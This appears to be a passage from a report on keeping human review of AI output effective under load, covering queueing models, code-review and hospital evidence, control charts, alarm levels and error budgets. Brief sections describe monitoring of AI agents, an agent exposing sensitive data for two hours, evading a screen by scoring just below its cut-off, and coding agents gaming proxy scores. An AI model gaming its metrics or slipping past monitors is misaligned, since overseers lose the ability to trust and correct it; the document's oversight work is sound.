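Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply the same formula to teams that check AI drafts. Their results are mathematical, and they did not observe any reviewers. In the model, a person either does a task by hand or reviews an AI draft that took almost no human effort to produce. Reviewers miss some errors, which return to the same team as rework.

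In Bartolucci and Vivo's main example, a task done by hand takes an hour, with little variation. With AI, the reviewer spends half an hour on each draft, but 15% of drafts contain an error that escapes review and takes over two hours to correct on average. The average task takes 51 minutes, nine fewer than by hand, but handling times vary far more. If tasks arrive at half the rate that the manual team could handle, the average wait rises from 33 minutes to 42, which cancels the saving. They call this the "variance wedge".

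The result reverses once the work would fill more than about 76% of the manual team's time. Above that load, the AI route has the shorter wait because the capacity it frees matters more than the extra variation. Below it, the total time from arrival to completion is at most about a minute longer with AI in this example. The example is therefore better evidence that average handling time is a poor guide to delay than that AI will make delays much worse.

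By the same reasoning, AI can relieve an overloaded team only if reviewing a draft and correcting its escaped errors together take less human time than doing the task by hand, and enough of the tasks go through AI. With the figures above, a team with 10% more work than it can do by hand would have to send at least 61% of its tasks through AI. If the excess were 18% or more, the team would still be overloaded even if it sent every task through AI.

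Bartolucci and Vivo warn that these calculations are wrong if people outside the measured team do the repairs. In the invented pipeline, 38 defects escape each week and each takes five hours to repair. That is 190 hours of work, more than the reviewers have in total. Utilisation is 80% only if other staff do all of it. If the reviewers did a tenth of it, they would have 119 hours of work a week and utilisation would be 95%.

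The model also suggests that reviewers will check less when they are busy, even if they are neither tired nor careless. An hour spent on one draft delays every other item in the queue, and this cost rises with congestion. A reviewer who weighs it against the harm from errors should open a draft only if its chance of containing one exceeds

cost of the delay ÷ (speed of finding errors × loss from an escaped error)

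In one calculation, Bartolucci and Vivo kept the number of drafts constant and made risky ones more common. Each draft then took more human time on average, counting the rework from escaped errors, so congestion grew and the threshold for checking a draft rose from an 11% chance of error to 33%. A draft with a 25% chance of error, which the reviewer would have checked before, now went through unread. The size of the increase depends on how much harm they assumed errors and delay do. Where an escaped error does great harm and delay does little, the threshold stays low even in a busy week. But reviewers feel the pressure of the queue and seldom see the escaped errors, so they may well act as if delay did more harm.

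### A company that set out to double its output

The best field evidence on overloaded review comes from a software company of several hundred engineers. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double, within a year, the number of code changes each engineer completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 changes proposed by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026, and logs of who used AI tools and when.

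The company reached its goal in the tenth month. Changes per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. To estimate AI's contribution, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. They cautiously estimate that AI raised output by about half. The rest of the doubling reflects company-wide trends.

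The total number of changes grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer faced about twice as many changes.

| Share of changes | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

These figures suggest that the amount of careful review per person stayed nearly the same. About 1.7 times as many changes received written comments, but 1.5 times as many reviewers wrote them, and the typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month. Reviewers handled the extra load mainly by approving changes without comment, which the typical reviewer did about twice as often as before. The number of changes that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

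He and colleagues tracked the time within which 90% of changes were complete. Across all changes, it rose during 2025 to a peak of about 66 hours and then fell. For changes that received a commented review, it peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, against 63 before the surge. The overall figure improved because more work bypassed the slow queue, partly because the company began letting AI review and approve some changes automatically late in the period. A manager who saw only that figure could easily have thought the company had caught up. Delay figures therefore need to be separate for each route through a pipeline.

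It is unclear whether quality suffered. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is evidence against a sudden collapse. But many faults don't lead to a reversal, and nobody planted defects to test the new arrangement. Bug fixes per developer rose to 2.6 times their former level, compared with 1.8 times for changes of all kinds, and He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old bugs or new ones. In a further check, bug fixes were no more common relative to new features after AI-written changes than after other changes. The company was also unusually willing to adopt AI and set no limit on its AI spending, and the review figures are simple trends without a comparison group.

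### Speed and safety in busy hospitals

Hospital researchers have studied the link between workload and errors for much longer. *The Impact of Work Load on Service Time and Patient Safety* (Kc and Terwiesch, 2009) covers about 3,000 heart and chest surgery patients and more than 17,000 trips by porters moving patients at an American teaching hospital. The porters served as a check because they still have to cover the whole distance, whereas a surgical unit can shorten a stay by sending a patient home too early.

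Both groups sped up when they were busy. A 10% rise in workload shortened surgical stays by more than two days, or about 20%, and a 20% rise cut half a minute from the average 13-minute trip. The surgical unit could not sustain this pace. A week with the workload 1% above average lengthened stays by almost six hours. A 10% increase in this accumulated overwork was associated with a 2% increase in the risk of death, and early discharge was associated with a small increase.

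In a review pipeline, the same pattern would look reassuring at first, because handling times would fall as the queue grew and so hold utilisation down. After some weeks of strain, handling times would rise, just when the team was least able to absorb the extra work. *Past the Point of Speeding Up*, a later hospital study, found a similar pattern. As wards filled, patients' stays first grew longer, then shorter, and then longer again once staff could no longer compensate by working harder.

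Kuntz, Mennicken and Scholtes studied the records of 82,280 patients with one of six life-threatening conditions in 256 departments of 83 German hospitals, and found that mortality rose sharply above 92.5% occupancy (Cambridge Judge Business School, 2014). Becker's Hospital Review's *The Tipping Point* adds that 17% of the patients experienced occupancy above that level, and that high occupancy accounted for one in seven deaths among them. *Stress on the Ward* attributes the sharp rise to the loss of reserves. Up to a point, managers can call in help and staff can take on extra work. After that, staff have to ration their attention, and stress makes them more prone to error.

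The 92.5% figure does not apply to other settings, and may not hold even for all hospitals. Niggli's *Excessive bed occupancy in hospitals leads to rising mortality* reports on a University of Basel study in which smaller hospitals reached their limit at much lower occupancy. Queueing theory predicts something similar, because a small team has less spare capacity to absorb a chance cluster of arrivals. Bed occupancy also differs from utilisation, which is measured in hours of work.

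*The Effect of Team Census on Outcomes in Trauma Patients* describes the evidence on doctors' workloads as contested, with some studies finding little effect on patients. It also cites a study of children's intensive care in which busy teams shortened their discussions of the less sick patients but not of the sickest. People can evidently ration attention sensibly when they know which cases are serious, but reviewers often can't tell, because an item that looks routine can contain a dangerous defect.

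When reviewers are overloaded, their record-keeping may suffer first. *Physician Workload and Hospital Reimbursement* (Powell, Savin and Savva, 2012) found that busier doctors in the trauma department of an American hospital gave fewer of their discharged patients a "high-severity" status, which brings the hospital 47.8% more money on average. The effect remained after adjustment for differences between patients, so less thorough paperwork is a likely explanation. Overloaded reviewers may likewise stop writing down why they approved or rejected an item, leaving the manager without the data needed to find out what went wrong.

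Patent examination is closer to reviewing AI output than surgery is. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less valid on average.

### Backlog, the oldest item and three delays

Utilisation doesn't show how much work is already waiting, so a report also needs the backlog, preferably in hours of work. Suppose the invented team receives 12.5 hours more work in a bad week than it can do. At its normal 80% utilisation, it would clear this backlog in half a week. At 97%, with four spare hours a week, it would need about three weeks, and another bad week would probably come before it finished.

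Reviewers under pressure may take the easy items first, which keeps the average wait short while a few difficult items, perhaps the ones that most need a decision, go untouched. Tracking the age of the oldest item makes this delay visible. If that age grows by a day every day, nobody is dealing with the item.

When an AI agent acts before anyone reviews its work, waiting in the queue is only part of the delay. Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring and adding up three periods: from the agent's action to the automatic flag, from the flag to the start of human review, and from there to a fix. In the OpenAI incident mentioned earlier, the first took up to 15 minutes, the second three minutes and the third two and a half hours. The wait for a reviewer was about 2% of the total, so a report on the queue alone would have made the response look excellent. Most of the delay came after a person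 had begun to look at the case, while the agent kept running. Adding reviewers would not have shortened that period much, but giving the first reviewer the authority and the means to pause the run might have.

The other two periods can also be long. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that an AI agent inside Meta exposed sensitive company and user data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it. Anthropic has said that its reviews almost always happen within a week of the activity, which may be fast enough to study how a model tends to behave but is far too slow to stop an agent.

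Pistillo and colleagues worry most about a sudden surge. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and people could review 50 a week, as Anthropic's staff do now, clearing them would take 100 weeks. Meanwhile, the agents could keep acting and setting off more flags. Pistillo and colleagues concede that a company could review faster in an emergency. Many of the flags would also probably concern the same event, so one decision could settle hundreds. The example also assumes that all 5,000 flags reach a person. Anthropic's automatic filters already cut about 100,000 flags a week to 50. If they filtered the new flags at the same rate, only two or three would get through, and reviewers would see no surge. Counting flags both before and after the filter would reveal the surge whether or not the flags reached reviewers.

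### What each remedy does to escaped defects

Suppose the volume in the invented pipeline grows by half, to 15,000 items a week, of which 300 are defective. The screen escalates 900 items, including 270 of the defective ones. Reviewing them all would take 150 hours, and the team has 125, so utilisation is 120% and 150 items a week go unread.

| Response in the invented pipeline | Utilisation | Escaped defects a week |
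|---|---|---|
| Hold every item until someone reviews it | 120% | 57, with a growing backlog |
| Release 150 unread items, chosen by chance | 100% | 98 |
| Cut every review to 8.3 minutes | 100% | 70 |
| Review the riskiest items first, release the 150 least risky | 100% | 63 |
| Raise the threshold until the screen escalates only 600 | 80% | 73 |
| Add reviewers, to 187.5 hours a week | 80% | 57 |
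| Limit inflow to 10,000 items a week | 80% | 38 |

The figures for the three releasing options count only the reviews that take place. The risk and threshold figures also depend on the assumptions that only seven of the 150 items the screen scored lowest are defective and that the higher threshold lowers the screen's detection rate from 90% to 84%.

Adding reviewers keeps the error rate where it was if the new reviewers are as good as the existing team. But hiring and training take months, and experienced reviewers have to do the training. Temporary help may be better for short peaks. *Past the Point of Speeding Up* estimates that flexible staffing at times of high occupancy could have saved the hospitals in its sample up to $138 million over 23 months.

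Sorting the queue by risk takes almost no effort and works much better than choosing items at random. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend it for AI agents, with close monitoring where failures would do the most harm and less elsewhere. They point to computer security, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss the important ones. The ranking should reflect the possible damage as well as the chance of a defect. It also depends on the screen's scores, so a new kind of defect that the screen scores as harmless will end up at the bottom of the list. Bartolucci and Vivo add that someone who wants to get bad material past reviewers can learn to keep its score just below the cut-off. Reviewing a few randomly chosen low-ranked items each week gives some protection against both problems.

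Releasing the least risky items unread has the same effect as raising the threshold. In the table, the higher threshold lets through ten more defects than sorting does because it removes 300 items from the queue instead of 150, but it also restores the team's spare hours. That trade-off may be acceptable, but someone should decide on it explicitly. A higher threshold makes utilisation, waiting time and cost all look better, and only planted defects or an audit of unescalated items would reveal the extra missed defects. He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may go through without human review, and to set targets for how much and how closely people review.

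In this example, cutting every review to 8.3 minutes lets 70 defects escape, compared with 73 under the higher threshold. But it leaves the team with no spare time, so the next increase would shorten reviews further.

Limiting inflow is the only option in the table that lets through fewer defects than full review of all 15,000 items would, because fewer items come in. But it also means that some output arrives later or never. A team could cap the number of AI-written changes waiting for review, so that the AI system pauses when reviewers fall behind.

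Naito argues that such limits differ fundamentally from the other remedies when the workload keeps growing. If the work grows by 30% a year, a team at 80% utilisation reaches full load in about ten months. Doubling its capacity or halving the work once would postpone that by 2.6 years. Slowing the growth to 15% would nearly double the ten months, and stopping it would prevent the overload. Naito did not calibrate his theoretical model on real institutions. He also wrote it for bodies that must accept submissions from anyone, such as patent offices and scientific journals, where turning work away raises questions of fairness. A company that reviews the output of its own AI systems can make them produce less.

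Better AI output would also relieve reviewers, though by less than one might expect. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (Herbold, 2026) simulated software teams of people and AI agents in 432 scenarios. Bugs that reached customers were the largest cost, and more capable agents saved money by making fewer of them and by needing less supervision. In the invented pipeline, an AI system that made half as many mistakes would cut escaped defects at 15,000 items a week from 57 to about 29, if reviewers could read everything the screen sent them. But utilisation would fall only from 120% to 103%, still slightly more than they could handle, because most of their queue consists of sound items, which the screen would go on flagging at the same rate.

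## Setting targets and alarm limits

A team can decide before a backlog forms how far each measure may move and who will then do what. Every response to an overloaded queue has drawbacks, and a team that first discusses them once a backlog has formed will tend to choose the quickest response. Deciding beforehand requires two kinds of number: a target, which is the result the pipeline should achieve, and an alarm limit, which is the value at which a specified person must take a specified action.

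Tanzania's civil aviation regulator, TCAA, recommends setting an alert level for each indicator, which marks an abnormal rate, and a separate target level for improvement. *Common Pitfalls to Avoid*, a chapter of an online textbook on control charts in healthcare, explains what goes wrong when people confuse the two. A hospital may want every acute caesarean completed within 30 minutes of the decision to operate. If a unit consistently takes longer, investigating each late case for a special cause will find nothing, because the delay comes from the way the unit normally works. To meet the target, the unit has to redesign its process.

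Suppose a customer of the invented pipeline wants no more than 20 escaped defects a week. The pipeline consistently lets through 38 a week, and the screen alone misses 20 of them, so reviewers could meet the target only by catching every defect that reaches them. An alarm set at 20 would go off every week, and people would start to ignore it. The target can still be used to argue for a better screen.

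### Collecting a baseline

A baseline is a record of each measure from a period when the pipeline was working properly. Planted defects and a random audit should confirm that it was, because limits based on a bad period make bad performance look normal. *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC*, an appendix to the same textbook, favours charts with 20 to 30 points, or about half a year of weekly figures.

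The baseline should come from ordinary work rather than a pilot, because reviewers may work more carefully in a pilot than they will a year later. At the Catharina Hospital in Eindhoven, staff correct the organ outlines that AI software draws on scans before radiotherapy. In *Statistical process control for performance monitoring and continuous quality assurance*, van Acht, van Gruijthuijsen and colleagues (2025) used live data to set limits for these corrections. Staff had corrected the outlines somewhat more in the tests before launch, probably because they took extra care, although the difference was not statistically significant.

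Each important item type needs its own baseline. In Ahuja's experiment, one AI model got 92.7% of all answers right but only 31.9% of those in the reconciliation task. That model would have passed an overall accuracy limit of 90%. Separate baselines can cause more false alarms, because smaller groups vary more by chance and each new series can produce its own.

### Limits from tolerable harm

The people who would bear the consequences, or someone answerable to them, first have to decide how many escaped defects are tolerable. Suppose they accept at most 50 a week in the invented pipeline, which at five hours each means 250 hours of repairs. With 200 defective items arriving, the formula for escaped defects gives

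200 × (1 − screen detection × reviewer detection) ≤ 50

so the product of the two detection rates must be at least 75%. If the screen catches 90%, reviewers must catch at least 0.75 ÷ 0.9, or 83.3%. If reviewers catch 90%, the screen must also catch at least 83.3%.

These two limits are safe only if one stage gets worse and the other doesn't. If both fell to 85%, neither would breach its own limit, but together they would catch only 72% of defects and let through about 55. The manager therefore also needs a limit on the product of the two rates. The limits also assume 200 defects a week. If the AI system started producing 270, about 51 would escape even with both stages working as well as before.

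The same reasoning gives a minimum review time. Under the earlier checking formula, reviewers who find 90% of defects in 10 minutes need 7.8 minutes to find 83.3%. If the average review time falls below that, someone should check whether reviewers have better tools or are skimming.

All these limits should be stricter if planted defects are easier to catch than natural ones. They should also trigger an alarm before harm becomes intolerable, while there is still time to act.

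### Limits from capacity

If the team wants utilisation to stay at or below 85%, it can accept 0.85 × 125 = 106 hours of work a week. At 10 minutes each, that allows about 637 escalations, or 6.4% of all items. At 11 minutes, it allows only 579, fewer than the team already receives. With 600 escalations a week, reviews can average at most 10.6 minutes each. The alarm should therefore be on utilisation, because a fixed limit on escalations becomes wrong when review times change.

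A ceiling of 85% is not especially cautious. A team at that level would reach 103% utilisation if escalations and minutes per item each rose by 10%, as in the earlier example. Some teams need a lower ceiling for part of their work. Bartolucci and Vivo take capacity to mean the capacity of the scarcest reviewers, such as specialists who handle escalations, rather than the total headcount. If only one person can judge legal questions, that person needs a separate utilisation figure.

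### Limits from ordinary variation

Harm and capacity determine what is tolerable, but a manager also wants to know when a measure has changed. Walter Shewhart's control chart, which dates from 1924, plots a measure over time with a centre line at its normal value and a limit on either side. For a share *p* of *n* items, the usual limits are

*p* ± 3 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

The square root is the standard deviation, or sigma, which measures how much the share varies by chance. For a 6% escalation fraction on 10,000 items, sigma is 0.24 percentage points, so the three-sigma limits are about 5.3% and 6.7%.

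The table compares these limits with the other two kinds in three different weeks. The first is the week described in the section on queues, which has more and harder items, assuming that reviewers keep up their standard.

| One week in the invented pipeline | Escalation fraction (limits 5.3% and 6.7%) | Utilisation (ceiling 85%) | Pipeline detection (floor 75%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalations and review times each rise by a tenth | 6.6%, inside | 97%, breached | 81%, safe |
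| Screen detection falls to 70% | 5.6%, inside | 75%, safe | 63%, breached |
| False-flag rate falls from 4.3% to 3.4% | 5.1%, outside | 68%, safe | 81%, safe |

The chart raises no alarm in the week when the queue is nearly saturated or in the week when escaped defects nearly double. Its only alarm is for an improvement. It tests whether the fraction has moved further than chance would explain, which has no fixed relation to whether the pipeline is safe. Statistical limits are therefore not enough on their own, but they are still worth having because they can reveal a change while the other two measures are well within bounds.

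The formula also becomes unreliable for small counts. *What are Control Charts?*, from the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, gives an example where events average 0.8 per period. The chance of a false alarm above the upper limit is then 0.9%, compared with about 0.1% for a normal distribution. The lower limit is zero, and a count can't fall below that, so a control chart can't show when a check that seldom raises a flag has stopped working.

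### When weeks vary more than the formula allows

The limits assume that every item has the same chance of escalation every week, but in practice the mix of items changes from week to week. At the escalation rates given earlier for routine and complicated items, the invented pipeline's escalated fraction would rise from 5.5% to 6.5% as the share of complicated items rose from 15% to 25%, even without chance variation.

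This problem gets worse as volume grows, because the formula's limits narrow while the real differences between weeks stay the same size. *Prime Charts for Count Data with Very Large Subgroups* gives 20 weeks of figures from English emergency departments, which saw about 280,000 patients a week, 95.3% of them within four hours. The standard limits for such numbers are only about 0.12 percentage points from the average. Sixteen of the 20 weeks fall outside them, so managers following the chart would have looked for a special cause in most weeks.

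The chapter recommends a correction by David Laney, which multiplies sigma by a factor based on how much successive weeks differ. For the hospital data, the factor is nearly 11. The limits widen to about 94.0% and 96.6%, and all 20 weeks fall inside them. When there is no extra variation, the factor is close to one and the chart hardly changes, so Laney recommends the correction as a safe default.

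Wider limits make real changes harder to see. If sigma in the invented pipeline were 0.4 points instead of 0.24, the limits would be 4.8% and 7.2%. It is better to first remove known causes of variation by charting routine and complicated items separately, then apply the correction to the variation that remains.

### CUSUM and EWMA charts for slow drift

An ordinary control chart tests each week's result separately, so it detects sudden large changes well but is slow to detect a small lasting one. If the invented screen's detection fell to 70% and stayed there, the fraction would average 5.6% and would take eleven or twelve weeks on average to fall below the chart's lower limit.

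A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, chart adds up small deviations. To watch for a fall, the manager updates a running total each week:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + normal value − this week's value − allowance)

The allowance stops ordinary variation from building up. According to the University of the Aegean's *Statistical Process Control* (2026), a set of lecture slides, the best allowance is half the shift one wants to detect. For a fall from 6.0% to 5.6%, that is 0.2 points. If every week came out at exactly 5.6%, the total would grow by 0.2 a week and pass an alarm limit of 0.7 in the fourth week, when it reached 0.8. Real weekly rates vary around 5.6%, but the average delay is still about four weeks, and false alarms are about as rare as with the ordinary chart's lower limit. Detecting the fault seven weeks sooner would prevent about 260 escaped defects, if someone repaired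 the screen at once.

An exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, chart smooths the series instead. Each new value might be 20% of this week's figure plus 80% of last week's average, so old weeks gradually lose influence. Lucas and Saccucci, in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*, credit the method to Roberts, who showed in 1959 that it is useful for detecting small shifts. With the 20% weight, the long-run limits for the invented fraction are 5.76% and 6.24%, one third as far from the centre as on the ordinary chart. If the fraction stayed at 5.6%, the average would cross the lower limit in the fifth week. The two charts are about equally suitable for this purpose, but an EWMA may be easier to explain because its line is still an escalation fraction.

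If sigma is really 0.4 points, a fall of 0.4 is a shift of only one sigma. For that shift, the software company SigmaXL gives average delays of about 10 readings with a CUSUM chart and 44 with an ordinary chart. With weekly readings, even the CUSUM would take about ten weeks on average to signal. That is a long time to run a screen that misses 30% of defects, so the manager still needs planted defects to test the screen directly.

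### Counting false alarms

When a process is stable and its data follow a normal distribution, a point falls outside three-sigma limits with probability 0.0027. This gives one false alarm in about 370 points, or about one every seven years for a weekly series. But a team that charts four measures for each of ten item types has 40 series. If the series vary independently, the team should expect 40 × 0.0027 = 0.108 false alarms a week, or about one every nine weeks. With two-sigma limits, it should expect nearly two a week.

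One false alarm every nine weeks is probably acceptable if checking it takes an hour, but it is too many if each alarm pauses releases. To reduce the total to one a year, the team would have to widen the limits to about 3.5 sigma, or 5.2% and 6.8% for the escalation fraction.

The series won't be fully independent, because more escalations also raise utilisation. False alarms then tend to arrive in clusters, and three simultaneous alarms may have one cause. *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025), which uses EWMA charts to find changes affecting part of a model's data, recommends setting the limits jointly when one system watches two statistics. A practical method is to replay past stable weeks through all the charts together and count how often any alarm would have gone off. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*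 (2026) does something similar for its charts of AI conversations, using the most sensitive threshold that keeps false alarms on stable data within a chosen rate. It never uses data containing the drift to set the threshold.

Adding rules to each chart, such as an alarm when several points rise in a row, also adds false alarms. *Common Pitfalls to Avoid* cites a set of four rules, popular in healthcare, that gives a false signal on almost half of stable charts with 24 points. The rule that causes the most false signals is an alarm for five successive rises or falls, which random numbers often produce.

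Even a good alarm rule can be wrong most of the times it goes off. *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC* describes simulations in which a relatively good pair of rules gave a signal on 885 of 1,000 charts with a real shift and on 73 of 1,000 without one. A signal was about 12 times as likely on a chart with a shift, but if only one chart in 50 had shifted, only about a fifth of the signals would be correct. The first response to a statistical alarm should therefore be a quick check.

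### Control charts in hospitals that use AI

Some of the best published accounts of control charts on working AI systems come from hospitals, but few hospitals appear to use these charts. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after release.

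In Eindhoven, van Acht and colleagues charted how much staff changed the software's outlines, a measure similar to adjudication effort. Over six months, they compared 3,093 outlines with the versions doctors approved. They used two-sigma limits for greater sensitivity, but counted an outline as an outlier only if at least three of four measures crossed their limits. This flagged 93 outlines (3%), and staff found that 12 of them were human errors.

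The charts also found 16 sustained shifts, defined as nine successive points on one side of the centre. Twelve were temporary and stayed within the limits. The other four were in outlines of the upper arm bone, which began to need much more correction after a software upgrade. Staff noticed the same decline in their daily work, so the alarm was correct, but the study did not establish that the alarm came before people would have complained. The researchers did not measure how many real faults the charts missed.

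*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes the monitoring of 17 radiology algorithms at the Mayo Clinic, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. The team bases limits for weekly counts on earlier years and reviews the charts every week. The alarms mostly revealed faults outside the algorithms themselves. Two algorithms fell to zero runs. One stopped because someone had changed the description attached to a type of scan, so the routing software no longer recognised it. The other stopped because a change to the technical systems had cut off its images. An unexpected peak in reviews of a third algorithm came from a new user who was opening the wrong results. Testing the algorithms' accuracy would not have found any of these problems.

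*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* notes that other groups have tried CUSUM charts on clinical AI. *KAISEN* (2026), a method for auditing models that predict patients' risks, tested alarm thresholds of four, six and eight sigma on 48 runs with artificial drift. Higher thresholds gave fewer false alarms but longer delays. In one group of patients, the eight-sigma threshold gave no false alarms, but *KAISEN* warns against choosing it on that basis, because a degraded model would keep scoring patients while the cumulative sum rose to the threshold. It recommends no default threshold. A hospital should first decide how many false alarms it can accept, then calibrate the threshold on its own patients.

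### Warning, action and stop levels

A single alarm limit can either catch most real declines or rarely raise false alarms, but not both. The seeded-defect detection rate, for example, is based on 69 seeds planted in the reviewers' queue over about four weeks. The alarm at 12 misses described earlier seldom goes off by mistake, but if reviewers' detection has fallen to the tolerable minimum of 83.3%, it goes off less than half the time. An alarm at nine misses would catch that decline 83% of the time but would also raise a false alarm in one period out of four. The team can use both limits, with a response that takes little effort at nine misses and a more demanding one at 12.

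The International Civil Aviation Organization sets three alert levels for each safety indicator, at one, two and three standard deviations above the previous period's average. ICAO's *Alert levels calculation* gives an example in which four yearly rates average 3 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the levels are 3.5, 4 and 4.5. This method is easy to calculate, but about one normally distributed point in six would exceed the first level by chance. An erratic year also raises the next year's levels, making the alarms less sensitive after a bad period, which doesn't happen with levels derived from harm or capacity.

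The next table sets out two levels for the invented pipeline.

| Measure | Normal value | Warning | Action level | Owner and response at the action level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation fraction | 6.0% | Outside 5.3–6.7%, or a CUSUM signal | A check that normally raises five flags a week raises none | Screen engineer holds the affected items and tests the check |
| Mean review time | 10 minutes | Above 10.6 minutes | Below 7.8 minutes | Review lead has a second person recheck a sample of quick decisions |
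| Seeds missed by reviewers, out of 69 | 7 | 9 | 12 | Review lead adds a second opinion on high-risk items |
| Queue utilisation | 80% | 85% | 95% | Operations manager limits the inflow of new items |

At the warning level, the same owner might plant extra defects or look at the breakdown by item type, which takes hours rather than days. The action level requires a response even if nobody yet knows the cause. Every owner needs a deputy and the authority to carry out the response, since an operations manager who has to ask permission to limit inflow may not get it until the queue has overflowed.

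The team also needs a stop level, at which it suspends releases. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a review of AI in pathology, recommends setting warning and stop thresholds in advance and suspending a tool when safety is threatened. It treats retraining as an option to consider after an investigation, because a shift may come from a new scanner or a different stain. A review team that retrains its screen whenever the fraction moves could likewise adapt it to a temporary fault.

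### Error budgets

Engineers who run large online services have a way to connect such levels to accumulated harm. They set a service-level objective, for example that 99.9% of requests must succeed over 30 days. The 0.1% of requests allowed to fail is the error budget. The burn rate is how fast errors use up that budget. A burn rate of 1 uses it up in exactly 30 days, and a burn rate of 10 uses it up in three.

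Google's *Alerting on SLOs* recommends matching the urgency of an alert to the burn rate, which is how fast a service uses up its error budget. An engineer on call gets an immediate message if the service uses 2% of its budget in an hour or 5% in six hours, burn rates of 14.4 and 6. Using 10% in three days, a burn rate of 1, only opens a ticket for the next working day. Google also checks a shorter period, one twelfth as long, so that the alert stops soon after the errors do.

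If the invented pipeline is allowed to let through 50 defects a week, its four-week budget is 200. It normally uses 152 of these, a burn rate of 0.76. When screen detection falls to 70%, 74 defects escape each week and the budget lasts less than three weeks. When the 200 defects of a new kind appear, 230 escape each week and the budget lasts six days. The fall in detection can wait until the next working day, but the new kind of defect needs attention at once.

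An escaped defect may not be found for months, whereas an online service registers a failed request immediately. The manager has to estimate the burn rate from seeds and random audits, so an alarm for escaped defects can't go off within the hour. Google has a similar problem with services that receive few requests. If a service with a 99.9% objective handles ten requests an hour, one failure gives a burn rate of 100 for that hour. Google can add artificial requests, which are much like seeds, but it warns that their successes can hide failures that affect only real users. A high catch rate on seeds can hide a new kind of defect in the same way.

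Google advises against another common remedy, raising an alert only when a problem has lasted for some time. In its example, a service fails completely for five minutes out of every ten. A rule that waits for ten bad minutes in a row never goes off, although the service uses up 35% of its monthly error budget. Similarly, a manager who acts only after three bad weeks in a row could miss a pipeline that fails every other week.

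A budget needs a written rule for what happens when it runs out. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) halts all changes and releases, except urgent fixes and security fixes, when a service has exceeded its budget for the past four weeks. A single incident that consumes more than 20% of the budget requires a written analysis with at least one top-priority repair. If people disagree about the calculation, the chief technology officer decides. The policy also covers miscategorized errors, so a team can't escape the halt by relabelling its failures. Thurgood stresses that the halt is meant to let the team concentrate on reliability, not to punish it.

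### Goodhart's law

People who have to meet a numerical target often find a way to change the number without improving what it measures. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. Jarmak describes how this typically happens in coding agents, where a proxy score keeps rising after independently measured quality has peaked. She advises watching the relationship between the two. Each of the four early measures therefore needs a second measure that is hard to improve in the same way.

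If a company tells the screen's engineers to keep the escalation fraction below 5%, they can meet the target by raising the threshold, which lets more defects through. A random audit of unescalated items exposes this.

Reviewers can meet a minimum average review time just as easily, by lingering over simple items while still rushing difficult ones. The detection rate for defects planted in difficult items shows whether the extra time is being spent on the items that need it.

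The catch rate for planted defects becomes unreliable if the review lead earns a bonus for reaching 95% and also approves the planted defects. Easy defects will slowly replace hard ones, perhaps without anyone intending it. The review team should track a second measure alongside the catch rate: the share of natural defects that the first reviewer missed and a second, independent reviewer found. Someone outside the team should also choose which defects to plant.

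A team might keep utilisation under its ceiling by returning difficult items to their senders with a request for more information. The items leave the queue and come back later as new arrivals. This would show up in both the share of items returned and the total time from an item's first arrival to its final decision.

Alarm limits distort behaviour less than targets do if crossing a limit brings help instead of blame. If every alarm leads to a reprimand, staff have a reason to keep the figure just inside the limit, so a figure that stays there week after week deserves a closer look.

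### Resetting the limits after a change

A new AI model, a new screen or a new review rule makes part of the baseline obsolete. *Common Pitfalls to Avoid* allows a new baseline only if the shift has lasted, is in the desired direction, has a known cause and is expected to continue. Some software recalculates limits automatically after a long run of points on one side of the centre, which the chapter strongly discourages.

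In the invented pipeline, a fall in the fraction to 5.6% can come from a better AI system, which justifies a new centre line, or from a weaker screen, which needs repair. Software that tracks only the fraction would reset the limits in both cases, making the weaker screen's rate the new baseline. Someone has to check the results from planted defects and a random audit before deciding whether to reset the limits.

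In the first weeks after a change, the manager has no valid statistical baseline. The limits derived from harm and capacity still apply, but the manager should recalculate them if the number of defects or the time a careful review takes has changed. This is a good time to plant extra defects, including some of the kinds the new model is likely to produce.

### Thresholds from other organisations

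None of the numbers in this section can serve as a general standard. Even the three-sigma limit is a convention. NIST calls the limit's false-alarm rate of about two in a thousand "a purely arbitrary number" and leaves the choice to whoever manages the risk. Ahuja describes his acceptance thresholds for AI tools in finance as one practitioner's view, published so that others can dispute them. The tolerable number of escaped defects depends on the damage each one does, and the right utilisation ceiling depends on the size of the team and how unevenly its work arrives.

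A borrowed threshold can also fail without anyone noticing. Google gives the example of a service that only has to be available 90% of the time. Even a total outage uses just 1.4% of its monthly budget in an hour, so an alert set at the recommended 2% would never go off. Similarly, if all of the invented pipeline's usual 200 defects escaped, the burn rate would be 200 ÷ 50 = 4, and neither of Google's two urgent alerts, set at 6 and 14.4, would go off.

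## Finding the cause when a measure moves

Several causes can set off the same alarm, and they need different fixes. If queue utilisation falls by a third, for example, the reviewers may be rushing, or someone may have raised the screen's threshold. Checking the other measures can usually show which cause is responsible.

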